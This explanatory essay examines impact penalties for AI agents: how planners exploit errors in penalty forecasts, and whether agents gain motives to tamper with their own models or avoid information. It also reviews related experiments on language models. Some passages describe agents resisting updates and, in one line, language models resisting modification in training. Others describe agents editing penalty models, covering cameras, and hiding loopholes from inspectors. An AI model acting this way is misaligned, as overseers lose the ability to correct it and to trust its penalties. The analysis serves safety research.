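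A separate change, letting the agents check what had happened, reduced false reports about the outcome by 27.8 points, although the benefit varied strongly between models. Wang also points out that without such a check, even a more capable model can't guarantee the right next step if a successful request and a failed one look identical to it. An impact penalty would have the same problem, because the agent couldn't know what state the world was already in.

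Feedback about actual damage can also change what agents do. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) told language-model agents which of their earlier changes had broken other teams' software. With this feedback, 20.7% of the changes the agents made for one another were harmful, down from 43.9%.

These language-model studies tested information and feedback, and none used an impact penalty based on the agent's own forecasts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested a penalty modelled on attainable utility with language-model agents, but replaced the Q-values with scores from separate overseers, so the penalty won't necessarily become more accurate when the agent gets better at predicting.

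## Whether a planner can exploit the errors that remain

No agent will predict perfectly, so some penalties will always come out too low. People who expect better prediction to make the penalty work assume these errors will become too small to affect which plan the agent picks. Yudkowsky expects a stronger agent to consider more plans, including odd special cases that an imperfect measure doesn't count as impact. Naiff and Goel similarly worry that a model that learns a check for impact from human feedback might also learn to exploit the check's mistakes.

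### Picking the plan that looks best

A planner compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest score (task value minus weighted penalty). Underestimating a plan's penalty raises its score, so the chosen plan is more likely than the others to have an underestimated penalty. This happens even if the estimates are right on average and the agent isn't trying to exploit the errors. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated.

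Suppose a planner compares N plans that have the same task value and the same true penalty, and the errors in the penalty estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is below the true penalty by σ times the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

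| Plans compared | Expected underestimate | With σ = 0.1 | With σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

If the agent's errors halve from 0.1 to 0.05 while its search widens from 100 plans to a million, the underestimate stays at about 0.25. But widening the search adds less and less to the underestimate. If the errors halved again, the planner would need to search roughly 10²³ plans to keep the underestimate at 0.25. So with errors like these, gains in accuracy eventually outweigh the effect of a wider search.

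If the plans really are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The danger is that errors make a bad plan score higher than a good one. Suppose μ is 1 and the planner compares one tidy plan with a million ruinous ones whose true scores are 0.4 lower. With σ at 0.1, the most overestimated ruinous plan looks 0.49 better than it is, so on average it beats the tidy plan by 0.09. With σ at 0.05, it falls short by 0.16.

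The underestimate is also smaller when the plans differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options. If their true values are one σ apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85σ to 0.54σ, and if they are two σ apart, it falls to 0.21σ. For options that are 0.1 apart, halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 therefore cuts the disappointment from 0.054 to about 0.01, a factor of five. (The calculation also assumes true penalties well above zero. Near zero an estimate has little room to be too low, and errors mostly inflate the penalties of harmless actions.)

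Errors are rarely independent. If the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ, the expected underestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A million small variations on 100 plans may give the planner little more than 100 independent chances to find an underestimated penalty. An error shared by all plans doesn't affect which of them scores best, but it can still do harm. The null action's penalty is exactly 0, so an error that makes every plan look safer favours acting over doing nothing.

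The assumption of normal errors matters most, because it makes very large errors almost impossible. A learned model can be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Suppose it gets the penalty right for all but one plan in 100,000, and for that plan it misses a disaster. A planner that tries 100 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one like this, while a planner that tries a million has a 99.995% chance. Halving the number of bad plans only lowers the second figure to 99.3%. The average error is tiny in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a strong planner will find a disaster that looks harmless.

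Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards the average for options of that kind. If plans of one kind have an average penalty of 0.5, and their true penalties vary as much as the errors do, the agent should adjust an estimate of 0.1 to 0.3. With the right averages, the top-ranked plan's adjusted penalty is correct on average however many plans the agent compares. When all the plans are equally uncertain, the adjustment doesn't change which of them ranks first, but it makes inaction more attractive. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to pick the right option or to know what the chosen one is worth. The adjustment requires the agent to know what is typical, which it may not know for the unusual plans that a wide search finds.

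### Penalties that are too low even with perfect forecasts

A loophole in the deviation measure can also make the penalty too low, even when the forecasts are correct. The agent that could disable its off-switch two steps ahead had exact Q-values, and its penalty was still only 1.

Naiff and Goel describe another loophole in attainable utility. The measure counts what the agent itself can achieve, so it can miss power that the agent gives to a separate system it doesn't control. Relative reachability counts only losses, so this loophole doesn't apply to it directly. Better forecasts may help the agent notice these loopholes, but closing them requires a different formula.

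*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways an agent can prefer one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to a better one. In reward hacking, the agent predicts correctly but has the wrong objective, and in model exploitation, it has the right objective but predicts wrongly.

The paper proves that an imperfect model almost always ranks some pair of policies wrongly if the agent can vary its behaviour freely. The exceptions are models that produce exactly the right ranking anyway and models under which every policy is equally good. This seems to favour Yudkowsky's side, but the mistake may be trivial. The paper also limits how large it can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting one step, measured by total variation. Rearranging the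 paper's formula, the true model and the agent's model can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

With δ at 0.001, this bound is 0.09 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 50 out of a possible 250 when γ is 0.996, the value that Turner and colleagues used. Reducing it to 0.1 with γ at 0.996 would require the agent's error to be at most about 1.6 in a million at every step. These figures are worst cases. The proof assumes a fixed reward, whereas an impact penalty changes with the model, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

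### Searching longer and doing worse

In experiments, some planners exploit errors in their models. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that use learned world models to reach a goal shown in a picture. In one task, the agent has to go through a door into another room. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the plan from every round in a simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model predicted better and better results. With 60 rounds, it was 28%.

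The cause was the selection effect. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20, so the planner was choosing plans mostly because of the model's errors. A plan's predicted cost barely distinguished plans that would work from plans that would fail. An agent that used the same model to check a suspiciously low penalty would probably have the same problem.

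Exploitation wasn't universal across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Of the problems solved in at least one round, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six.

The results are also mixed on whether accuracy helps. In the door task, the training data recorded the agent as moving half as far as it really did. Correcting this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. On another task, a change cut the model's error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. The difference is only a few problems, so it doesn't show that accuracy made things worse. But the result suggests that a designer has to fix the particular errors that the planner uses, which average error may not reveal.

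One way to find those errors is to let the planner fail. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grip missed. Better search couldn't fix that. Retraining the model on the planner's own failures raised success in the harder setting from 83.4% to 88.6%, and doing the same with a second model raised its success from 66.6% to 84.8%. This supports the view that errors shrink with experience. With an impact penalty, though, the failures would be side effects, and the agent would have to cause some of them before the model could be retrained on them.

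Replanning every few steps also helps. In the one task where *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual reward, an agent that looked only a short way ahead and replanned at each step received about the reward it had predicted. In Tian and colleagues' door task, an agent that searched for only 10 rounds and could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time. But missing a door is a mistake a robot can correct by trying again, unlike breaking a vase.

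None of these experiments used an impact penalty. A penalty is one more predicted number in the score, so the same planners would presumably select for errors in it as well. How often this would lead to serious damage is unknown.

### A surcharge for uncertainty

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means making the agent avoid actions whose results its model can't predict well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula:

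adjusted reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the model's uncertainty about the action, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. To apply this to an impact penalty R, a designer could add λu to R. Naiff and Goel consider overestimating impact the safer mistake, because it only makes the agent less useful.

Designers often estimate u with an ensemble, several models trained to make the same prediction. Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong. When Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five models in the door task, success rose from 39% to 61%. Their own method reached 76%. It uses a small network to infer which actions would have led to the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions don't match. *Back on Track* (2026) instead keeps the search close to familiar actions, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

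Pessimism can make agents perform worse. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recorded data with surcharges of different sizes. On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the average score was 80.1 with no surcharge, 80.4 with λ at 0.2, and 57.4 with λ at 5. On one of these tasks, though, a surcharge raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On four maze tasks, even a λ of 0.04 cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Using 100 models instead of five helped more reliably, raising the average on the walking and running tasks from 65.9 to 80.1. These scores measure only how well the agents did their tasks. For an impact penalty, some lost performance may be acceptable if it means fewer accidents.

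Disagreement also tends to understate how wrong the models are. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of five models that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked predictions well from more to less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the models' predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated ensemble. One reason is that the five models share 89% of their parameters, so they make many of the same mistakes. Running each model forward separately raised the figure to 33%. To match the real errors, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 over one step and by 42 over 368 steps, so no single λ would be right for every horizon. Singh didn't train an agent with the surcharge, so how much this matters in practice is untested.

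The added penalty shrinks as the model improves, because models trained on more data usually make more similar predictions. Ni and colleagues cite a standard bound under which the error for a situation falls with the square root of the number of times it appears in the data. A hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth, and an added penalty that tracks the error falls with it. This is partly what designers want, since the agent should have more freedom where it knows more.

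But the selection effect also depends on how many plans the agent compares, and the surcharge doesn't take that into account. Suppose a designer sets the surcharge at 2.5σ, which covers the expected underestimate for 100 plans. When σ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the surcharge falls from 0.25 to 0.125. If the agent now compares a million plans, the expected underestimate is 0.24, and the surcharge covers only about half of it. The designer would have to raise λ to 4.9 to keep up. (If all plans are equally uncertain, a surcharge of any size only affects whether the winner beats doing nothing.)

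Disagreement can also fall for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that measured uncertainty doesn't fall steadily as training data increase, and that it collapses as networks get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that the collapse occurs because a large model can itself behave like an ensemble. Averages over many members resemble each other, so two such models may agree even where neither predicts reliably. An agent with a larger network could then have a smaller surcharge without predicting any better.

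*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that the disagreement among an ensemble's models can disappear while the true uncertainty remains. In its example, a hidden coin flip determines what usually happens in one situation, but all the training data come from another situation, where the coin has no effect, so the data contain no information about the coin. During training, every model learns to predict even odds. In an experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Young also shows that when the data leave the models free to differ, their disagreement can depend mostly on their random starting values and may be far too large or too small.

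An agent that almost always acts has a similar problem with the inaction world. If its models all assigned even odds to the cat breaking the vase while the robot stands still, the surcharge would be close to 0. In Young's simplest case, a single observation from the missing situation settles the question, so a robot might learn more from occasionally standing still than from thousands more walks.

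## Whether the agent gains reasons to influence its own forecasts

An agent that calculates its own penalty might gain from deliberately making its forecasts worse, or from leaving them bad. Armstrong and Levinstein list this among the known problems with their approach. In their design, the AI calculates the penalty, R, with its own probability module, P′. An AI that can rewrite its own code could change P′, and therefore R, so the same plan would get a different penalty even though its effects on the world would be the same.

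Armstrong and Levinstein give one argument that an AI's ability to influence its own forecasts shouldn't matter. An AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to have low impact too, so it won't make a change that lets them do damage. But they think bad programming could still be disastrous. Suppose the designers define P′ as "the output of that box over there". The AI can then change P′ by opening the box and rewiring it. Wanting a low R doesn't prevent this, because rewiring the box is a way to lower R. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want designers to define P′ abstractly, so that the definition doesn't depend on any particular device.

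Even an abstract definition can miss implicit estimates that the AI makes elsewhere, for example in the software that prepares the inputs for P′. If that software removes the vase from the camera image, P′ can register no impact even when it works as designed.

### Fooling a model that the agent also needs

Naiff and Goel think that an agent has even more reason to tamper with its world model than with its reward. Tampering with its reward only gets the agent a better signal, whereas making itself believe that its impact is low lets it use drastic means to achieve things in the real world. Their formal version of the long list of variables assumes that the agent doesn't deceive itself in this way.

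The difficulty with their claim is that the agent also uses its world model to plan. The tidy plan from earlier has a task value of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, and the ruinous plan has a task value of 1 and a penalty of 0.9. With μ at 1, the tidy plan scores 0.7 and the ruinous plan 0.1. If the agent edits its model so that the ruinous plan's penalty disappears, that plan could score 1. But the edited model may also cause the agent to make mistakes while it carries out the plan. If the plan succeeds with probability s and scores 0 when it fails, its average score is s, so the edit raises the agent's average score only if s is above 0.7. If the penalty has its own model, which the agent doesn't use for planning, editing that model leaves s at 1 and gains the agent 0.3.

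*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect for cameras and other sensors. An agent that fakes observations it shares with its reward function loses information it may need, but nothing discourages it from faking observations that only the reward function uses. Naiff and Goel's claim is therefore most convincing for a separate model, such as the impact classifier they suggest training.

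Sharing a model gives only partial protection, because planning doesn't use every part of it. The robot never experiences the world in which it did nothing, so a false belief about that world barely affects its performance. If it changed its model to predict that the cat would break the vase anyway, its penalty for breaking the vase would fall to 0, and it could deliver the box as well as before. The edit would have to be narrow, because a robot that expected cats everywhere to knock things over would also plan worse.

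### Today's model or a later one

Whether the agent gains from such an edit depends on which model its objective uses to score plans. Suppose the agent considers editing its penalty model and then carrying out the ruinous plan. If its objective uses the model it will have after the edit, this sequence scores 1. If its objective uses its current model, the ruinous plan still scores 0.1 despite the edit, and the agent prefers the tidy plan. Armstrong and Levinstein's argument about a committed AI holds for an agent that uses its current model, but not for one that uses the edited model.

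Everitt and colleagues analyse this choice with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from an agent's decisions to whatever they affect, and from there to its reward. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. Today's model already exists when the agent decides, so no arrow can lead to it. (The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.)

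Scoring plans with the agent's current model creates a different problem if the agent foresees that its model will change. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models, a reward formula that uses these numbers would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. An agent that foresees this may want to keep its current model.

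An agent could resist a real improvement for the same reason. Suppose the robot's model predicts that vases never break, so the straight line has no penalty. The robot expects that a retrained version of itself would take the detour, which reduces its reward by 0.05 per delivery. According to its present model, that version would lose 5 units of reward over 100 deliveries for no benefit. The robot would therefore give up as much as 5 units of reward to avoid learning that vases break.

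Everitt and colleagues' remedy is an agent that plans as if its present model will make all its later choices. This assumption is false, but it means that the agent expects no loss from an update and has no reason to prevent one. The result requires a fixed reward function and a private model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people read the agent's forecasts and respond to them, the model isn't private. (*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on AI systems that only make predictions, warns that predictors scored on accuracy can gain by making the world more predictable.)

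With this remedy, the agent also won't protect its model from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues think some agents may already work this way, including those trained by Q-learning, whose values assume that the agent will choose the best actions later, even if it won't.

### A reason not to look

An agent can also influence its forecasts by choosing what to learn, without editing anything. In the earlier example, a storm will hit one of two towns, and an action sends it to the other. If the action is worth 0.5 to the task and μ is 1, acting without a forecast scores 0.5, because penalty A is 0. After a forecast that is right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.8 and acting scores −0.3, so the agent does nothing and scores 0. Before looking, it would therefore give up as much as 0.5 of its score to avoid seeing the forecast.

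| Chance that the forecast is right | Penalty A after looking | Score for acting | Best score | Most the agent would give up to avoid looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column is the smaller of v and μ(2q − 1), where v is the task value and q is the chance that the forecast is right. The agent's motive to avoid the forecast grows with the forecast's accuracy until the forecast would stop the agent from acting at all. Beyond that point the motive stays at v, because the agent already loses the full value of the task.

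An agent that has already seen one forecast may want another. Suppose it has seen a 90% forecast and plans to do nothing. A second, independent forecast of the same quality will contradict the first with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two would then cancel out, the penalty would return to 0, and the agent could act for a score of 0.5. The second forecast is therefore worth 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, only because it might make the agent uncertain again.

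The agent can't gain much more by consulting further forecasts. If it is an ideal Bayesian, its confidence in the first forecast must stay at 90% on average, whichever forecasts it plans to consult. The probability that its confidence ever falls to 50% is at most 20%, so no series of forecasts is worth more than 0.1.

Economists have studied similar behaviour in people who avoid medical tests because they care about what they believe as well as what happens. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) notes that for many people who avoid information, the wish to know depends on their prior beliefs. The storm agent likewise avoids a forecast when it is unsure and wants another when it is nearly certain.

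People can also care about changes in their beliefs, and *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019) distinguishes this from caring about the beliefs themselves. A penalty on changes would affect when the agent wants to learn something. Suppose the penalty adds up the size of every change in the agent's probability that a particular town will be hit. Going straight from 50% to certainty gives a penalty of 0.5. Seeing the 90% forecast first gives a penalty of 0.4, and learning the truth later adds 0.18 on average, for a total of 0.58. The agent would therefore rather learn the truth all at once than in stages, and would most prefer not to learn it at all.

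### Why information can hurt

For an ordinary agent, free information does no harm on average, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. Good published this result in 1967, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of decision theory. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof. For any fixed action, the expected value before the information arrives equals the average of the expected values after it arrives. Choosing the best action after seeing the information therefore does at least as well on average as any fixed action.

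The equality holds because ordinary expected reward is linear in the agent's beliefs. As *Convex Is Back* (2025) explains, it is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by that state's probability. Penalty A isn't linear. It is 0 before the forecast and averages 0.8 afterwards. The agent can't avoid this increase by ignoring the forecast, because the penalty depends on what it now believes. Even if it acts exactly as it would have without the forecast, its score falls from 0.5 to −0.3.

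*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test for whether an observation can be valuable, based on whether it gives the agent information about its reward that its decision and other observations don't. In a causal diagram of the usual case, an observation can affect the reward only by changing the decision. Penalty A adds a second route, from the forecast to the agent's belief and from the belief to the penalty.

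The effect is a loss because penalty A is convex. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) studies teams of agents whose rewards are convex in their beliefs, which suits tasks that aim to gather information. Such rewards rise on average as the agents learn more. An impact penalty with the same shape counts against the agent, so learning more lowers its score unless the information also helps it find a better plan. The storm agent would look at the forecast if doing so showed it a way to do its task for 0.6 without moving the storm.

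Armstrong and Levinstein have a more general worry, which is that R isn't a utility function. They cite an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an agent whose goal isn't one will try to change that goal. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), if better information makes an agent worse off, that agent can't be a Bayesian maximiser of expected utility. The storm agent is an example. It knows that looking would leave it 0.5 worse off, so it would gain by rewriting its objective to use the beliefs it had before the forecast. It might then look and divert the storm anyway.

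Good's theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's actions don't change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. That condition can fail in games against other agents, where more information can hurt even an ordinary agent. In the storm example, the uncertain state is where the storm is heading on its own, which the agent's choice doesn't affect, so the penalty alone causes the loss.

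### Penalties without this motive

Penalty B removes the motive to stay ignorant because it is linear in the agent's beliefs. Diverting the storm has a penalty of 1 both before and after the forecast. With μ at 1, the agent does not divert the storm either way, so it loses nothing by seeing the forecast. But B also counts every chaotic effect, so it can saturate.

The motive can also return if the agent calculates B using unpaired simulations. A 90% forecast then raises the penalty for diverting the storm from 0.5 to 0.82. At μ = 0.6, the score for acting falls from 0.2 to 0.008, so the agent would again prefer not to get the forecast.

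Attainable utility gives a mixed result. In the earlier example of the locked door with two possible codes, the penalty for jamming the keypad is 0.5 if the agent would have to guess the code and 1 if it knows the code. Suppose the task requires jamming the keypad and is worth 0.8. Without the code, the agent jams the keypad and scores 0.3. With the code, jamming would score −0.2, so the agent does nothing and scores 0. It therefore has a reason not to read the note.

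Suppose instead that somebody is about to read the code aloud. The agent will learn it if it does nothing, so switching off its microphone lowers what it can achieve from 1 to 0.5, which adds a penalty of 0.5. Jamming the keypad then adds another 0.5, for a total of 1, the same as if the agent had listened and then jammed the keypad. An agent with this penalty gains nothing by blocking information it would otherwise have received, at least when an auxiliary reward depends on that information. It may still avoid information it would have to seek out.

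A designer could also keep penalty A but calculate it once for the whole plan, using the agent's beliefs before it reads the forecast. Reading the forecast then no longer adds to the penalty. But the agent can also read the forecast and divert the storm whichever town the forecast names, knowingly swapping the town that will probably be hit. This plan has a penalty of 0 because, on the agent's earlier beliefs, each town still has an even chance of being hit. A plan that favoured one town would still be penalised. If the agent diverted the storm only when the forecast named the first town, that town's risk would fall from 50% to 10%, and the penalty would be 0.4.

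Using today's beliefs is stricter than using today's model. A model turns evidence into beliefs, so the beliefs that today's model produces will still change with tomorrow's forecast. Everitt and colleagues' remedy stops an agent from wanting to influence its later models, but the agent could still avoid evidence.

Another approach comes from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which examines whether agents that learn their objective while pursuing it can manipulate what they learn. A learning process is riggable if the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers, and uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. An ideal Bayesian can't rig its own beliefs by choosing which evidence to look at. The storm agent's forecast gives each town an even chance on average, whether or not it looks. But the agent can rig penalty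 A, which averages 0 if it doesn't look and 0.8 if it does.

The paper's counterfactual method makes a learning process uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the agent is scored by what it would have learned under a fixed policy. In the storm example, the designer would penalise the agent as though it had read the forecast. If it acts without looking, it still expects a penalty of 0.8, because either forecast would have produced that penalty. Acting scores −0.3 whether or not the agent looks, so it no longer benefits from ignorance. Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure has a similar effect if its background information and ideal estimator are fixed.

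To use this method, the designer has to decide what the agent should have looked at, and the agent has to predict what it would have found. Everitt and colleagues warn that the calculations can require a lot of computing power. Such an agent may also seek more information and use harmful means to get it, such as forcefully interrogating its user.

### What trained systems have done

No experiment seems to have tested an agent that could influence the forecasts behind its own impact penalty. Overman and Bayati tested a penalty on language-model agents, but it comes from separate overseers, so it doesn't answer the question. A simple test could put the storm in a gridworld, offer the agent a free forecast, and record whether the agent looks at it. Researchers could then repeat the test with penalties A and B.

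The closest recent evidence comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026). Four language models had to decide whether to launch systems in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity, and they could inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling scored 0. One part of the study used 50 scenarios to separate the penalty for inspecting the evidence from the consequences of having inspected it. When inspecting carried no penalty and created no obligations, all four models inspected the evidence every time.

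| Conditions for looking | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no obligations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, must deal with problems, launch may be delayed or cancelled | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Free, must deal with problems, no threat of cancellation | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Costs 60 points, no obligations | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The second row most resembles the storm example, because the model could lose its payoff by looking. Only o3 responded strongly, and most of the effect disappeared when Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation. The effect of the 60-point deduction for inspecting is harder to interpret, since declining to inspect can be sensible. If a problem has a 10% chance of existing and would certainly make the launch fail, inspection raises the expected score from 75 to 90 before the deduction, so it is worth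 only 15 points.

The monitor classified none of the models' explanations for skipping as deliberate ignorance. That is weak evidence about their reasons, because Tafveez also found that the models often didn't mention changes in wording that had affected their decisions. Some of the 50 scenarios were chosen because models had been less willing to look in them, so the percentages don't show how often models avoid evidence in general.

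Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning systems that can improve their performance by changing their future inputs. A content recommender, for example, can change its users' interests or drive some users away. In a simulation of this example, strong meta-learners (systems that also learn how to learn) improved their performance by causing such changes.

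In Krueger and colleagues' tests, whether a system influenced its later inputs depended partly on how it was trained. Adding meta-learning could reveal a previously hidden incentive to do so, even though the task was the same. Systems trained with Q-learning also sometimes failed, so designers shouldn't assume that this method makes an agent indifferent to its later inputs. Both kinds of system passed when Krueger and colleagues applied a countermeasure.

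Present-day language models don't clearly behave like either kind of agent. OpenAI published an excerpt of reasoning in which a model wrote that it cared only about its grade for the current conversation. A model that consistently reasoned this way would have no motive to shape its later versions, but it might still try to influence its current score. In artificial tests, language models have resisted modification during training, as an agent might if it wanted to keep its current predictive model.

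## Whether the penalty's model can be held fixed while the agent's model improves

If an agent uses one model both to plan and to compute its penalty, improving the model for planning can also change the penalty. Designers could avoid this by giving the penalty its own model. They could freeze a copy of a learned predictor, train a separate classifier to recognise impact, or have the agent learn from people which changes matter. They could instead let the penalty's model change and adjust the penalty weight μ to compensate.

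### Freezing a learned predictor

The simplest way to hold the penalty's model fixed is to train a predictor, stop its training and use it for the penalty from then on, as Turner and colleagues did with the Q-network in SafeLife. Designers have to freeze the forecasts for acting and for doing nothing together, because updating only one can create a penalty for harmless actions.

If the penalty's model is frozen, the same action in the same situation always gets the same penalty, so earlier tests remain valid for the situations they covered. Freezing also makes it easier to follow Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to define the AI's probability estimator abstractly. A frozen network is a fixed mathematical function, which the designer can write into the objective. If the agent alters the copy in its memory, the objective still refers to the original function. With an estimator that keeps learning,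 the designer would have to specify which changes count as learning and which as tampering. But even a frozen network needs inputs, and the agent might lower its penalty by covering the camera that supplies them.

Freezing the penalty's model doesn't by itself remove the agent's motive to avoid information, because the frozen model still takes in new observations. If that model can read weather forecasts, a 90% forecast raises penalty A from 0 to 0.8 for diverting the storm, so the agent would still rather not look. If the frozen model can't read forecasts, the motive disappears, but the agent can then read the forecast with its planning model and knowingly divert the storm without a penalty.

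The larger problem is what the agent learns after the freeze. Suppose the penalty model has learned that vases break when something hits them. The robot later discovers that driving at full speed shakes the floor until the vase falls off its shelf. Taking the detour at full speed is worth 0.98 to the task, compared with 0.95 at normal speed. With μ at 1 and a true penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, the scores are:

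| Plan | Task value | Score with frozen penalty | Score with updated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, hits the vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detour at normal speed, vase stays whole | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Detour at full speed, vase falls | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The frozen model predicts no collision, so the penalty for driving at full speed is 0. The robot's planning model correctly predicts that the vase will break, but this doesn't affect the penalty. If the penalty had used the planning model, it would have risen to 0.5, and the robot would have kept to normal speed. The more the agent learns after the freeze, the more harm can go unpenalized.

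Designers can avoid this particular failure by freezing only the list of variables. They fix "the vase is whole" as something to compare, and the agent's current model predicts whether it will be true. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-graining works this way. The penalty then includes the shaken vase as soon as the robot learns about vibration, but it still misses damage to anything that isn't on the list. It also changes with every improvement in the forecasts, which is what freezing was meant to prevent. (Their undetectability measure instead fixes an ideal predictor, but the agent still has to estimate what that predictor would conclude.)

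### Updating at intervals

A compromise is to retrain the penalty model periodically and inspect each new version before the agent uses it. Suppose that each month the agent discovers two new ways of causing damage that the penalty misses, and each update covers everything discovered so far. With an update every six months, the penalty misses an average of six at any given time. With monthly updates it misses an average of one, but people have to do six times as many inspections.

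Inspectors could compare the old and new penalties for the same test plans. A rise from 0 to 0.5 for driving at full speed is a welcome correction, but a rise from 0 to 1 for opening a window, because the new model includes the butterfly effect, is a step towards saturation. Both changes come from more accurate forecasts, so inspectors can't choose which version to approve on accuracy alone.

Inspections of random plans can also easily miss the rare errors that a wide search would find. If the new version misses a disaster in one plan out of 100,000, an inspection of 1,000 random plans has only about a 1% chance of including such a plan.

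An agent that expects an update may also try to use a loophole before the update closes it, or hide the loophole from the inspectors. In Everitt and colleagues' remedy, the agent plans as if it will use its present model for all its later choices. This should remove the motive if the agent treats its penalty model the same way.

### Training a separate classifier

Naiff and Goel suggest teaching a model about impact only after it has learned how the world works, so that later changes in its world model don't disrupt what it has learned about impact. People would rate the impact of the model's actions, and developers would train on those ratings without changing the model's predictions, for example by training a separate impact classifier. They compare this to a classifier that other researchers trained to recognise descriptions of injuries.

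If the classifier takes the world model's internal numbers as input, training the model further can change what those numbers represent and make the classifier's ratings meaningless. A classifier that takes pictures or ordinary descriptions of predicted outcomes would be more robust. It would probably recognise a vase broken by shaking as damage, because the pieces on the floor look much the same however the vase broke. The model's forecasts could then improve while the standard for judging them stayed fixed.

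A separate classifier is an easy target for tampering, because the agent doesn't need it for planning. Its effect on information avoidance depends on how the designer uses it. Suppose it rates the difference between each possible outcome of acting and the matching outcome of doing nothing, and the agent averages these ratings. The penalty is then linear in the agent's beliefs, like penalty B, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

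Naiff and Goel give several reasons why impact should be easier to learn than human values as a whole. People who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is impactful. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was impactful. Where people disagree about impact, a cautious designer can treat an action as impactful if anyone does. The classifier can also use indirect signs. The moon's disappearance would count as a large impact even for people who don't care about the moon, because of its other effects.

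The cautious rule can make an agent nearly useless. If each of 100 people mistakenly objects to a harmless action 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one person will object to about 63% of harmless actions.

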